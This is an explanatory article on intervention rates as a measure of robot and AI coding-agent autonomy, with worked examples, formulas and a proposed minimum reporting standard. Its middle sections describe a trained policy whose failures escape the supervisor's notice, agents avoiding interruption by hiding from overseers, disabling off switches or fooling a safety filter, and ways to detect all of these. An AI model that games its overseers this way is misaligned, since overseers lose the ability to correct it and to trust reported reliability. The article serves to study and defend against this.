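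A small count is weak evidence about the intervention rate, whatever unit the rate is reported in. If interventions happen independently and at a steady rate, an eight-hour shift without one is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as one every 2.7 hours.

### Hourly rates from 2026

Hourly rates are rare, and the clearest recent example comes from a company testing its own product. *Habilis-β* (2026), by the company Tommoro Robotics, proposes measuring a robot over an hour of continuous work. The robot repeats the same task, and people reset the scene only when it can't go on. The *mean time between interventions* is then

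$$\text{MTBI} = \frac{T}{K},$$

where $T$ is the length of the run in seconds and $K$ is the number of interventions. Tommoro compared its model with π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence, both in simulation and on a real humanoid robot doing logistics work. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures.

| | Tasks completed per hour | MTBI | Interventions per hour | Interventions per completed task |
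|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot, Habilis-β | 124 | 137.4 s | 26 | 0.21 |
| Real robot, π0.5 | 19 | 46.1 s | 78 | 4.1 |
| Simulation, Habilis-β | 572.6 | 39.2 s | 92 | 0.16 |
| Simulation, π0.5 | 120.5 | 30.5 s | 118 | 0.98 |

On the real robot, Habilis-β went three times as long between interventions as π0.5 and needed about a twentieth as many interventions per completed task. In simulation, it went 1.3 times as long between interventions and needed a sixth as many per task. A faster robot makes more attempts in an hour, so it has more chances to fail. Someone staffing a site needs the hourly figure, but the per-task figure is more useful for judging the policy.

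An "intervention" here also differs from a takeover in HG-DAgger. Tommoro records one whenever the robot exceeds the task's time limit or, on the real robot, whenever an operator aborts the run. The person then resets the scene and does not have to steer the robot. The time limit therefore affects the result. A robot that did nothing would time out repeatedly and its MTBI would equal the limit, so a longer limit would make it look more reliable.

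There are also figures from robots at customers' sites, but in other units. In February, Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two companies that use its models. Weave, whose robots fold laundry in a San Francisco laundromat, counts interventions by its remote staff per full load of laundry. That count halved when Physical Intelligence included Weave's data in the model's pre-training. Ultra, whose robots pack online orders in warehouses, reports a full shift at 96.4% autonomy.

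If autonomy means the share of time without human control, as it does in Weave's figures, people controlled Ultra's robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. That could be 17 one-minute interventions or 200 five-second ones, which would be very different jobs for the remote staff. Ultra also chose the shift for a video, so it may not be typical.

Other companies publish success rates and throughput, which show only indirectly how often somebody had to help. According to Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026), Xiaomi claims that its humanoid robot succeeds 98% of the time at feeding nuts to a car production line, up from 90.2% in March. If the line still runs at 76 seconds per cycle, that would mean almost eight failures in an eight-hour shift, by the article's calculation. The number of interventions, the way Xiaomi counts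 attempts and the time needed to clear each error are unknown, according to the article.

Verdict's *Siemens trials Nvidia-powered humanoid robot for factory logistics* reports that a robot at a Siemens factory in Erlangen moved 60 containers an hour, worked continuously for over eight hours, and succeeded in more than 90% of its attempts to pick up and place a container. At a 90% success rate, it would fail about six times an hour. Whether it worked continuously in any useful sense depends on whether it recovered from those failures itself or needed a person to step in.

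Independent reviewers rely on the same material. Based on interviews with roboticists, *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) puts the reliability of warehouse picking robots at over 99%, possibly 99.9%. The people on call would have to deal with ten items per thousand at 99%, but only one at 99.9%. One of these robots, Amazon's Vulcan, calls a person when it can't handle an item, which Rivière and Denain describe as rare.

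AGIBOT, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, has proposed measuring useful work instead. Its metric, described in PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback*, multiplies the number of active robots by their autonomous working hours and by their output relative to a benchmark for the task. Ten robots that each work autonomously for eight hours at half the benchmark output would score 40. Interventions lower this score mainly by reducing autonomous working time. A robot that needed a five-second rescue every minute would lose only about 8% of its score, even though somebody would have to stand beside it all day.

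### What an intervention costs the person

A person on call has to do the rescuing and also has to drop whatever else they were doing. Hoque and colleagues combine the two in a formula for *supervisor burden*:

$$B = C\,(L + I).$$

$C$ is the average number of interventions per episode and $I$ is the average number of human actions in each. $L$ is the switching delay, measured in steps, and covers both taking over and handing back. (The earlier example from LazyDAgger applied the delay to each switch separately, so $L = 10$ here corresponds to $L = 5$ there.)

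In the peg-insertion experiment, Hoque and colleagues ran each policy 20 times after training, with a supervisor available. The *intervention-aided success rate* is the share of these runs that succeeded. The table below shows the average numbers of interventions and human actions over successful runs only, and the other columns are calculated from these averages. With no delay, the burden equals the number of human actions.

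| Method | Aided runs completed | Interventions per run ($C$) | Human actions per run (burden at $L=0$) | Human share of steps | Burden at $L=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 17/20 | 4.00 | 19.5 | 20% | 59.5 |
| LazyDAgger | 11/20 | 1.73 | 12.6 | 12% | 29.9 |
| HG-DAgger | 20/20 | 1.15 | 17.1 | 14% | 28.6 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 20/20 | 1.35 | 21.3 | 20% | 34.8 |
| ThriftyDAgger, no novelty test | 12/20 | 0.33 | 2.5 | 2% | 5.8 |
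| ThriftyDAgger, no risk test | 18/20 | 1.39 | 9.8 | 8% | 23.7 |

SafeDAgger and ThriftyDAgger have the same human share of steps. But SafeDAgger's supervisor took over four times per run, for about five actions each time, while ThriftyDAgger's took over 1.35 times, for about sixteen. With no delay, SafeDAgger is slightly less of a burden, although the difference is much smaller than the variation between runs. With a delay of 10 steps, it is 71% more of a burden. The two are level where

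$$4.00L + 19.5 = 1.35L + 21.3,$$

which gives $L \approx 0.7$, so a delay of a single step is enough to reverse the ranking. The simulator paused until the supervisor pressed a key, so the robot never had to wait. A person coming back from a card game or another robot would take much longer than one step.

The formula has no term for watching. It gives HG-DAgger a lower burden than ThriftyDAgger at both delays, although HG-DAgger's supervisor had to watch all 121 steps of an average run to take 17 actions. But a supervisor who is already watching can take over faster, so it isn't quite fair to give both methods the same $L$. It is probably best to report watching time separately, because how much it matters depends on whether the person could otherwise have been doing something useful.

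### Rescues in runs that fail anyway

ThriftyDAgger without its novelty test is the best system in the table by every measure except success. Its robot asked for help in only about one in three successful runs, but it completed just 12 of 20 runs with help available. The same policy had succeeded in 49 of 100 trials alone, so having a supervisor on call made little difference. With the novelty test, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 73 of 100 trials alone and in all 20 runs with help available.

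Without the novelty test, the robot presumably asks for help too rarely because its risk estimate is unreliable in unfamiliar states. Hoque and colleagues say the estimate should be trusted only near states it was trained on, and the novelty test identifies the others.

The averages also leave out the failed runs. Hoque and colleagues excluded them because a failed run continues until the 175-step limit, which would make poor policies appear to take more actions. The reason is sensible, but the exclusion hides a lot of human work. Across all 20 runs, the supervisor of the version without the novelty test intervened 12 times and took 157 actions. The 12 successful runs account for only about 4 of those interventions and 30 of the actions, so roughly four-fifths of the supervisor's actions went into runs that failed anyway.

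Dividing all interventions by the number of completed tasks corrects for this. The version without the novelty test then needs 1.00 intervention per completed task instead of 0.33. The full method needs 1.35, so most of that version's apparent advantage disappears. LazyDAgger's figure rises from 1.73 to 2.73 because nine of its runs failed even with the supervisor's help. The figures for HG-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger do not change because both completed every run.

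### Return on human effort

With many robots and several people, the question becomes how much a fleet produces for the help it gets. Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023) presents a measure called *return on human effort*, from the paper that introduced Fleet-DAgger. Fleet-DAgger is a family of methods for deciding which robots in a fleet get human attention. Each robot gives itself a priority score, and the robots with the highest scores get the available people. The measure is the expected value of

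$$\text{ROHE} = \frac{M}{N}\cdot\frac{\text{total reward}}{1 + \text{total human actions}},$$

for $M$ people and $N$ robots, with both totals covering all robots and all time steps. The 1 prevents division by zero when nobody helps. Apart from that 1, the formula is the reward per robot divided by the number of actions per person.

Suppose 100 robots and 10 people complete 5,000 tasks using 2,000 human actions, with one point of reward per task. The return is $0.1 \times 5000/2001 \approx 0.25$. If the people instead take 10,000 actions and the fleet completes 8,000 tasks, the return drops to 0.08, but a warehouse that has already paid its staff for the day would still prefer the 8,000 tasks.

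The factor $M/N$ doubles the return if 20 people instead of 10 share the same 2,000 actions, because each person does half as much and the formula doesn't count idle time. The measure is therefore best for comparing ways of allocating a fixed staff to a fixed fleet. Its inventors used it this way, comparing five allocation methods in simulation with 100 robots and 10 programs acting as people. They also ran tests with four real robot arms and two remote operators.

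The return can also favour a system that gives up easily. With one point per completed run, one person and one robot, ThriftyDAgger's return over the 20 aided peg runs is $20/427 \approx 0.047$. Without the novelty test, the return is $12/158 \approx 0.076$, although eight of the runs failed. A failed run loses only its point in this calculation. If a failure breaks a part or blocks a conveyor belt, the reward has to include a penalty for it.

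### When a machine does the intervening

All of these measures attribute the robot's need for help to its policy. That stops being true once another program can help as well.

Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, added a learned helper to HIL-SERL. The helper works in three stages:

1. It estimates how close the robot is to finishing the task and adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate. A single bad moment doesn't trigger it, but sustained stagnation does.
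2. It searches a memory of past interventions for a similar situation and picks a promising state that the robot reached later in that run.
3. A separate recovery policy steers the robot towards that state.

Deng and colleagues define the intervention rate as the number of intervention steps divided by all robot steps during training. The rate averaged 34.3% over five tasks on a real arm with HIL-SERL alone and 14.6% with the helper. Success after training rose from 81% to 88%, but with 20 tests per task that gap could easily be due to chance. The drop in human work is much clearer, but it is weak evidence that the policy got better, because a program was now making interventions that a person used to make.

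*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the October successor by an overlapping group, separates the two kinds of help. It gives the robot one automated helper that steers it back to the path of a successful demonstration and another that follows a task plan made of pre-programmed movements. A scheduler learns when to use each helper and when to leave the policy alone, and a person can still take over for safety.

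Over five tasks, people controlled 0.77% of the training steps, compared with 54.03% for HIL-SERL, where all the help came from a person. People and programs together controlled 56.04%, so the policy controlled a slightly smaller share of the steps than under HIL-SERL. Human work fell almost entirely because programs provided the help instead.

Towel folding is the extreme case. Nobody touched the controls during training, so the human share was 0.00%, and the finished policy succeeded 85% of the time. When Lin and colleagues removed the helper with the pre-programmed movements, the policy never succeeded in the same training time. The 0.00% reflects a helper that was good at folding towels, or at least good enough to learn from, and it doesn't include the work of writing that helper.

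None of this makes *UniIntervene++* misleading, because it reports both rates and measures success separately. To check the policy's competence during training, the scheduler regularly reserves a stretch of steps in which neither helper may act, and compares the robot's progress with a demonstration. If the policy passes several times in a row, the scheduler lengthens the next stretch. On a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% over training, while its success rate in separate tests rose from 0% to 88%. The separate tests were needed to show that the share of control followed skill in this case.

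The two papers also show how poorly intervention rates travel. They come from the same university, use the same model of robot arm and share HIL-SERL as a baseline. On the three tasks with matching names, HIL-SERL's rates were:

| Task | June paper | October paper |
|---|---|---|
| Tube insertion | 30.2% | 39.7% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 30.5% | 63.1% |
| Folding a towel | 49.8% | 76.6% |

The whiteboard rate doubled, although the final success rate was 85% in both papers. The set-ups may have differed, for example in the length of training, or the operators may have been stricter. A developer who compared a new method's rate with one from an older paper could therefore find a large improvement, or miss one, for reasons unrelated to the method.

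### What the supervisor was told to do

The operator's instructions can account for part of such a difference. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) includes a written procedure for supervisors because its experiments showed that the timing of interventions strongly affects learning. The supervisor does the whole task for the first three to five episodes. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, the supervisor must let it explore until time runs out rather than step in. The supervisor takes over again only after five failed episodes in a row, and then does the whole next episode.

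This may well be good teaching, but it can keep the intervention count low even when the robot always fails. After the opening phase, a robot that never managed the task would have one intervention in every six episodes. If the episodes were equally long, the human share of steps would be 17%, less than half of what HIL-SERL needed to reach an 85% success rate on the October paper's whiteboard task. A supervisor told to step in as soon as the robot goes off course would record at least one intervention per episode for the same robot.

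### A minimum report

A published intervention rate should come with:

- **Totals for all runs, including failed ones.** These are the number of runs, hours, completed tasks, interventions, human steps and robot steps, from which readers can work out whichever rate they need. For ThriftyDAgger's aided peg test, most of this fits in a line: 20 runs, 20 completed, 27 interventions, 426 human steps, 1,696 robot steps.
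- **What counts as an intervention.** It could be a takeover, a reset, an emergency stop, an answer to a question or a timeout. If timeouts count, the report should give the time limit.
- **What triggers one.** For a human gate, this means the supervisor's instructions. For a robot gate, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* recommends describing the detector and the data used to calibrate it, because the rate is very sensitive to the threshold.
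- **Automated help, separately from human help.** The report should also say which parts of the helper somebody had to write or demonstrate for the task.
- **Success with help and success without it.** The test without help should switch off automated helpers as well as people. Both figures need the number of trials.
- **The person's other time.** This covers watching, the delay in taking over and handing back, and how many robots each person looked after.
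- **The stage of development.** A robot that is exploring during training needs more help than the same robot at work, so the report should say which it was, and whether the policy changed during the count.
- **Who measured it, and how they chose the period.** One shift picked for a video is much weaker evidence than every shift in a month.

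## When the count is also the training target

A developer can publish every item in such a report and still mislead readers if the policy learned from the same interventions that the report counts. The count tracks reliability because people usually step in when the robot is about to fail. Training on interventions can make the count a poor measure of reliability, because it favours any behaviour that reduces takeovers, even if the robot fails just as often.

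### Two behaviours, one supervisor

Suppose a robot packs parts into trays, and training can settle on either of two behaviours. In behaviour A, the robot drops one part in ten in plain view. In behaviour B, it works fast and leaves half of the parts badly seated, which is hard to see from the supervisor's chair. The supervisor takes over once for every failure they notice, and never otherwise. The numbers are invented:

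| Per 100 episodes | Behaviour A | Behaviour B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes without help | 90 | 50 |
| Failures | 10 | 50 |
| Failures the supervisor notices | 10 | 5 |
| Interventions | 10 | 5 |

RLIF gives a reward of −1 for each takeover, so, ignoring the discount, A has a total reward of −10 and B has −5. Training therefore selects B, which halves the published rate from 10 interventions per 100 episodes to 5 but lowers the success rate from 90% to 50%.

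This can happen without the robot deceiving anyone. B scores better whenever the supervisor notices fewer than one in five of its failures, because its 50 failures then cause fewer than 10 takeovers. A developer who never trains on takeovers but always keeps the policy version that needed the fewest would make the same mistake.

The problem arises when the supervisor notices one behaviour's failures much more readily than the other's, not from inattention alone. If they noticed one failure in ten under both behaviours, A would have 1 intervention and B would have 5, and training would pick A.

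### The assumption that breaks

RLIF's guarantee relies on the takeover model described earlier, in which the supervisor takes over with probability $\beta$ if the robot's action is objectionable and $1-\beta$ if it isn't. Luo and colleagues assume that $\beta$ is a single constant above one half. To apply this to the example, treat each episode as one action, which is objectionable if the episode fails. The expected number of interventions per 100 episodes is then

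$$\text{A: } 10\beta + 90(1-\beta) = 90 - 80\beta, \qquad \text{B: } 50\beta + 50(1-\beta) = 50.$$

A has fewer interventions than B whenever $\beta$ is above one half. At $\beta = 0.95$, the value used in the simulations, A has 14 and B has 50, so training leads to A, the right behaviour.

The proof needs a single $\beta$, but in the example the supervisor reacts to A's failures with probability 1 and to B's with probability 0.1, so no single value fits. As a result, a failure under behaviour B is penalized a tenth as much on average as one under behaviour A.

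A robot that never failed would still beat both behaviours, with no interventions. The theorem assumes that such a policy exists, or at least one the supervisor would never object to. But a real robot with limited practice often has to choose among imperfect behaviours. Needless takeovers make this problem worse. If the supervisor steps in during 5% of good episodes, even a perfect robot has 5 interventions per 100 episodes, and a robot that always failed would score better if the supervisor noticed fewer than 5% of its failures.

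In published robot experiments, interventions have mostly fallen as success has risen. Luo and colleagues show this for the pen-turning task. But their simulated supervisor judged every action with the same value function and the same $\beta$, so it had no blind spot where the policy's errors could go unnoticed. Their tests with a human operator used tasks where failure is hard to miss, such as putting a peg in a hole.

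Even with a reliable supervisor, avoiding interventions may not be enough to define the task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) shows that this objective normally narrows the choice to a set of policies that avoid takeovers equally well, without identifying the best one. The paper therefore starts from an existing policy and uses interventions to improve it, without treating them as a full description of the goal. This should also help against behaviour B if the starting policy came from good demonstrations, because the demonstrations teach the robot to seat the parts properly, and that training doesn't depend on anyone watching.

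### Why a rate can fall

It helps to write out what goes into an intervention rate. If a robot does several kinds of task and the supervisor steps in at most once per episode,

$$\text{rate} = \sum_k w_k\,\big[f_k\,d_k + (1-f_k)\,a_k\big].$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of episodes that are of kind $k$, and $f_k$ is the probability that the robot would fail such an episode alone. $d_k$ is the probability that someone steps in when it would fail, and $a_k$ is the probability that someone steps in when it would have succeeded anyway. Several quite different changes can lower the total:

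| What happened | What changes in the formula | Success without help on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The policy improved | $f$ falls | rises |
| The supervisor became more tolerant | $d$ and $a$ fall | stays the same |
| The gate became quieter | $d$ and $a$ fall | stays the same |
| The tasks became easier | $w$ shifts towards tasks with a low $f$ | stays the same |
| The failures became harder to notice | $d$ falls | can fall |

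Self-driving cars show how much an intervention count depends on the supervisor. California requires companies testing there to report each year how often their cars disengaged from autonomous mode. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) examines the 2022 and 2023 reports and finds that the human driver started 86% of disengagements on average, in some cases out of an abundance of caution. According to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, Cruise co-founder Kyle Vogt said that the company's drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other road users, or in situations that the car could have handled. A company could cut these takeovers by giving drivers different instructions, without changing the car, while training drivers to be more careful would raise its disengagement rate.

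If the robot decides when to ask for help, a developer can lower the intervention rate directly. In ThriftyDAgger, the user sets the intervention budget, so the intervention count that Hoque and colleagues report depends partly on that setting. Halving the budget should roughly halve the number of requests, however good or bad the policy is.

Vogt also complained that the count was pushing companies to test and demonstrate their cars in easier places. Such a shift can lower the rate a lot. Suppose a car needs 10 takeovers per 1,000 km in the city and 1 on the motorway. If it drives half its distance in each, the overall rate is 5.5. If it does nine-tenths of its driving on the motorway, the rate is 1.9. Even if the car then needed 20% more takeovers in both places, the rate would be about 2.3, less than half the original figure.

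Automatic gates can miss failures too. As a baseline for their own method, Deng and colleagues built a system with a learned failure detector that uses camera images. Its F1 score, which combines missed failures and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.33 for inserting a memory module and 0.25 for folding a towel. They explain that the detector is unreliable when failures look subtle. If the two kinds of error were equally common, a score of 0.25 would mean that it caught a quarter of the failures and three-quarters of its alarms were false. A policy trained to avoid that detector's alarms would still have many ways to fail undetected.

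Training on takeovers changes only the policy, so it can lower $f$, which is the intended effect, or $d$, which is behaviour B. A robot that chooses where it works could also change $w$. The other causes come from people, who may have good reasons for changing an instruction, a threshold or a test route. If they also have to publish the rate, they have a motive to favour changes that lower it.

### The labels run out

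A falling intervention rate also leaves less to learn from. HG-DAgger records labels only while the person has control. Each training round in Kelly and colleagues' experiments was meant to add 2,000 labels, but the last HG-DAgger round added fewer because by then the policy kept out of unsafe situations without help. A more relaxed supervisor would also have produced fewer labels, but Kelly and colleagues could tell that the policy had improved because they measured collisions and road departures on the same eight obstacle layouts for every policy.

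The shortage is worst for the rarest failures. A robot that fails once in 1,000 five-second attempts must run for nearly an hour and a half, not counting resets, to receive a single RLIF penalty. The remaining corrections may also be less useful, since Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the finished policies' actions generally scored at least as high as people's corrections in the same states.

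Failures that nobody notices can be worse than missing data. Korkmaz and Bıyık point out that Sirius and the older IWR method train on the robot's own actions wherever nobody stepped in. In behaviour B, nobody steps in during 95 of 100 episodes, and 45 of those are failures. Sirius would therefore copy all 95, though at a reduced weight, even though almost half failed. RLIF would give the 45 failures the same reward of 0 as the successes. HG-DAgger doesn't train on the robot's own steps, so it would neither copy the failures nor learn from them. HABC labels an undisturbed run by its outcome, which avoids the problem as long as someone checks the outcome.

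Developers can get more labels by sending the robot into situations that are hard for it, but this raises the intervention count. Collecting good data and publishing a good rate call for opposite choices of task, so it is better to do them in separate runs.

### Should a robot learn to avoid interruption?

A takeover penalty deliberately trains a robot to avoid human intervention, an effect that some AI safety research tries to prevent. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) asks how a person could repeatedly interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to avoid interruptions. Its example is a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, and the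 robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner wants the outside boxes brought in.

Their condition, *safe interruptibility*, is that an agent should learn to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. During an interruption, a fixed policy, such as "stop moving", replaces the agent's own policy $\pi$. The agent is safely interruptible if, in the situations it reaches while people keep interrupting it,

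$$V^{\pi^*}_t - V^{\pi}_t \to 0,$$

where $V^{\pi}_t$ is the reward it would collect by following $\pi$ without interruption from time $t$ on, and $V^{\pi^*}_t$ is the most that any policy could collect. Interruptions also have to fail occasionally, though ever more rarely, so that the agent can still find out what would have happened.

Some standard algorithms meet this condition and others don't. Q-learning and Sarsa both learn the value of an action by moving their estimate towards a target:

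$$\text{Q-learning: } r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a'), \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}).$$

Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, even if an interruption prevents that action. Sarsa uses the action that actually came next, which may be the interruption, so it learns that states where people interrupt are worth less. Orseau and Armstrong make Sarsa safely interruptible by replacing that action with one drawn from the agent's own policy.

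RLIF also uses an off-policy algorithm, but this doesn't make it safely interruptible, because the penalty for a takeover is part of the reward $r_t$ that Q-learning maximizes. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the operator has already written a correct reward for the task, so the agent can ignore interruptions and still learn from that reward. RLIF's only reward is the takeover penalty, so a robot that ignored takeovers would have nothing to learn from.

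One could reply that in ordinary robot tasks, avoiding takeovers is the aim, since a takeover means that the robot was about to jam the peg or leave the road. Langlois and Everitt (2021) give this some support in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. They prove that Q-learning and similar methods converge to the policy that would be best if nothing ever changed the agent's actions. An agent trained this way doesn't try to get around its supervisor, but it also doesn't learn to avoid damaging itself, since damage also changes its actions.

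Langlois and Everitt also describe two undesirable ways an agent might avoid having its actions changed. It might move to states where it has more freedom, for example by hiding from the overseer or disabling an off switch in advance. Or it might choose actions, or even a form of policy, that look acceptable to the overseer at that moment. They cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to fool a trained filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

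The reply seems right for a robot arm whose supervisor steps in only when it makes mistakes and can see all of them. It is weaker when people take over for other reasons. A takeover penalty would teach the warehouse robot to stay out of the rain, and a car to avoid places where its driver often takes over to be polite. The reply also weakens when the robot can affect what the supervisor sees. Even an arm that can't reach the supervisor's mouse can block a camera with its gripper.

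WHIRL partly addresses this problem by keeping predicted takeovers out of the critic. In Langlois and Everitt's terms, this should remove most of the robot's incentive to seek out places with less supervision. The robot can still gain by choosing actions that only look fine, as in behaviour B.

### Checks, in order

The first measure to use is the autonomous success rate on held-out tasks. The policy runs on tasks it didn't train on, with nobody able to help, and the result is judged by the state of the tray or the peg. This check would expose behaviour B immediately. Every version attempts the same tasks without help, so easier tasks or a gentler supervisor can't inflate the score. Hoque and colleagues used 100 trials per method in simulation and 15 on the physical robot. Fifteen trials are usually enough to tell a 90% success rate from 50%, but telling 90% from 85% takes nearly 700 per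 policy at the usual standards of statistical reliability. Someone may still have to stand by with an emergency stop, and any trial they stop has to count as a failure.

The robot should be tested with the supervisor absent in a way it can detect, because its policy may depend on their presence. *Parenting* (2019) tests this in a grid world where stepping on a certain cell brings a punishment only while a supervisor is there. The agent learned from a person's feedback with the supervisor present and then ran without one. It behaved optimally in 96 of 100 trials. In the other 4 it ran into a wall, apparently because the unfamiliar scene confused it and not because it was taking advantage of the supervisor's absence.

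**The next step is to count interventions under a fixed gate and supervisor protocol.** The gate's thresholds, the operators and their written instructions should stay the same for every version of the policy, whatever happens in training. This shows whether a lower intervention rate comes from the policy or from the way people intervene. The operators should stay the same because their skill can affect the results. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* had a skilled and an unskilled operator each train a robot to push a T-shaped block. After an hour, HG-DAgger's success rate averaged 63%, with a confidence range that reached down to 40%, while the paper's own method stayed around 74%.

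The protocol should say when to hand back control as well as when to take over. *AutoIntervene* (2026) notes that when the operator hands back manually, the intervention can continue into states the policy already handles, depending on the operator's judgement and how quickly they press the button. This inflates the human share of steps. AutoIntervene hands back automatically once the robot is in a familiar state and the policy's action resembles the demonstrations.

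Runs that serve only to measure take extra robot and operator time. It also helps to include an old version of the policy in each round without telling the operators which version is running. If the intervention rate for that unchanged policy falls, the change came from the operators. This check misses hidden failures, though, because operators can overlook them in every round without changing the rate.

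The next step is to review a random sample of the episodes in which nobody intervened and check how they ended. In behaviour B, 45 of the 95 undisturbed episodes are failures, so a review of ten would find about five on average, with only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding none. The review also gives an estimate of $d$, the share of failures that the supervisor notices, which is 5 out of 50 here. If only 2% of undisturbed episodes were failures, the reviewer would have to check about 150 to have a 95% chance of finding one.

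Reviewing recorded runs needs no additional robot time, and it works on a robot that is already in use. But the reviewer needs information that the supervisor lacked, such as another camera angle or a measurement of the finished part, because someone who watches the same video will probably miss the same failures.

**Finally, at least one group of graders, or one measuring instrument, should produce judgements that never become labels or rewards.** Once the reviewers' findings go into training, the policy starts to learn what the reviewers overlook, just as it did with the supervisor. Keeping some judgements out of training means giving up labels just when interventions are becoming rare. The protection is also incomplete, because a developer who tries twenty versions of a policy and publishes the one the graders liked best is in effect training on their judgements, though more slowly. The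 graders should therefore score the final version on tasks that played no part in choosing it.

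## Measuring language-model agents by interventions

The best records of interventions on language-model agents come from coding agents. A coding agent reads and edits the files of a software project and runs commands, while a programmer steers it by typing. In each *turn*, the user sends a prompt and the agent works until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user stops it. A *session* is a series of turns on one piece of work. An *interruption*, where the user stops the agent in the middle of a turn, is the closest equivalent to grabbing a robot's controls.

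### Fewer interventions and more success

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports human interventions per session, a measure similar to those robot companies use. Among Anthropic's own staff using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the average fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same months, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

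The success figure is a weaker measure than an autonomous success rate, because staff were there to help and Claude judged from each session whether the task had succeeded. If neither the user nor Claude noticed a mistake, the task would count as a success. The success figure also covers only the hardest of four categories of task, while the intervention figure is an average per session, which would fall if staff started handing over more small jobs. Better models and tools are probably the main cause of both changes, but staff may also have become better at giving instructions.

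### Experienced users interrupt more

The same study finds that, among users outside the company, those with around 10 sessions of experience interrupt Claude Code in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. If a higher rate simply meant a worse agent, the agent would be getting almost twice as bad as users gain experience.

The more likely explanation is that the gate changes. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turn these requests off completely in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Suppose the agent tries to edit the wrong file once in 20 turns. A new user who reviews each action can refuse the edit without interrupting. An experienced user who has approved everything in advance sees the edit and stops the agent. The agent makes the same mistake in both cases, but the interruption rate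 is 0% for the first user and 5% for the second.

Anthropic adds that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would naturally need more input.

A falling intervention rate is just as hard to interpret, because an influx of new users can lower it without any change in the agent, as more motorway driving lowers a car's takeover rate. Claude Code's user base, for example, doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

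The unit matters too, as it did for robots. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, finds that the agent typically takes about 5 actions after a novice's prompt and about 12 after an expert's. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, not time spent with the tool. But if experienced users' turns also averaged 12 actions and new users' turns 5, experienced users' 9 interruptions per 100 turns would be 0.75 per 100 actions, against 1 per 100 for new users, so new users would interrupt more often.

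The person also affects whether the work succeeds. In the expertise study, 15% of novices' sessions ended in success with hard evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28–33% for users at intermediate level or above. Among sessions that ran into trouble, novices abandoned 19% with no code written, while the other groups abandoned 5–7%. Someone who gives up quickly may hardly intervene, so counting interventions per session can make an abandoned task look like a smooth one.

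### Why people interrupt

Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common were:

| Reason for interrupting | Share | Had the agent made a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | sometimes |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | perhaps, though its work so far may be right |
| The user had enough help to carry on alone | 7% | no |
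| The user wanted to do the next step, such as testing | 7% | no |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% | no |

At least 19% of interruptions therefore had nothing to do with an error. Corrections of the agent's work fall mainly within the first 32%, which also includes cases where the user left something out of the prompt. The study doesn't list the less common reasons behind the other 32%. Treating the whole interruption rate as an error rate would be wrong, and corrections could make up well under half of interruptions.

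Claude Code's own stops are a similar mixture. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21%), to clarify a vague request (13%), to ask for passwords or access (12%), and to get approval before acting (11%). A more capable agent might need less clarification, but it would still need people to give it passwords and access.

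### Objections that come after the turn

Interruptions also miss most of what users object to. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected sessions that open-source developers had chosen to log in public. They first released the data in April, and by September it held almost 18,000 sessions from 707 projects. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns. After 45.7% of turns they *pushed back*, meaning that their next prompt did one of three things:

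- corrected the agent ("you changed the wrong file"),
- rejected its work ("undo that"), or
- reported a failure ("it's still crashing").

So for every interruption there were about ten objections that came once the agent had finished.

The 45.7% figure is a rough estimate. Two people labelled 90 prompts and agreed on whether 85 of them were pushback. But a small language model labelled the full data set, and it matched the human labels only 79% of the time. If its errors were all in the same direction, the true rate could be about 21 points higher or lower. The "correction" label also includes users who change their minds ("on second thought, skip the tests"), so some of the pushback has nothing to do with mistakes. On the other hand, the data leave out sessions in which the user discarded everything, because the logging tool publishes a session only when the user commits some code.

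The timing of interruptions can reveal things that their total number doesn't. Claude Code has a planning mode, which ends when the agent presents its plan and moves on to carrying it out. That step makes up 0.1% of all the agent's actions but 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption. A user who stops the agent there is reviewing a plan before any code has changed, much as ASkDAgger's teacher judges a pick before the robot makes it. Intervening at this point takes little effort and can prevent a later intervention that would take much more.

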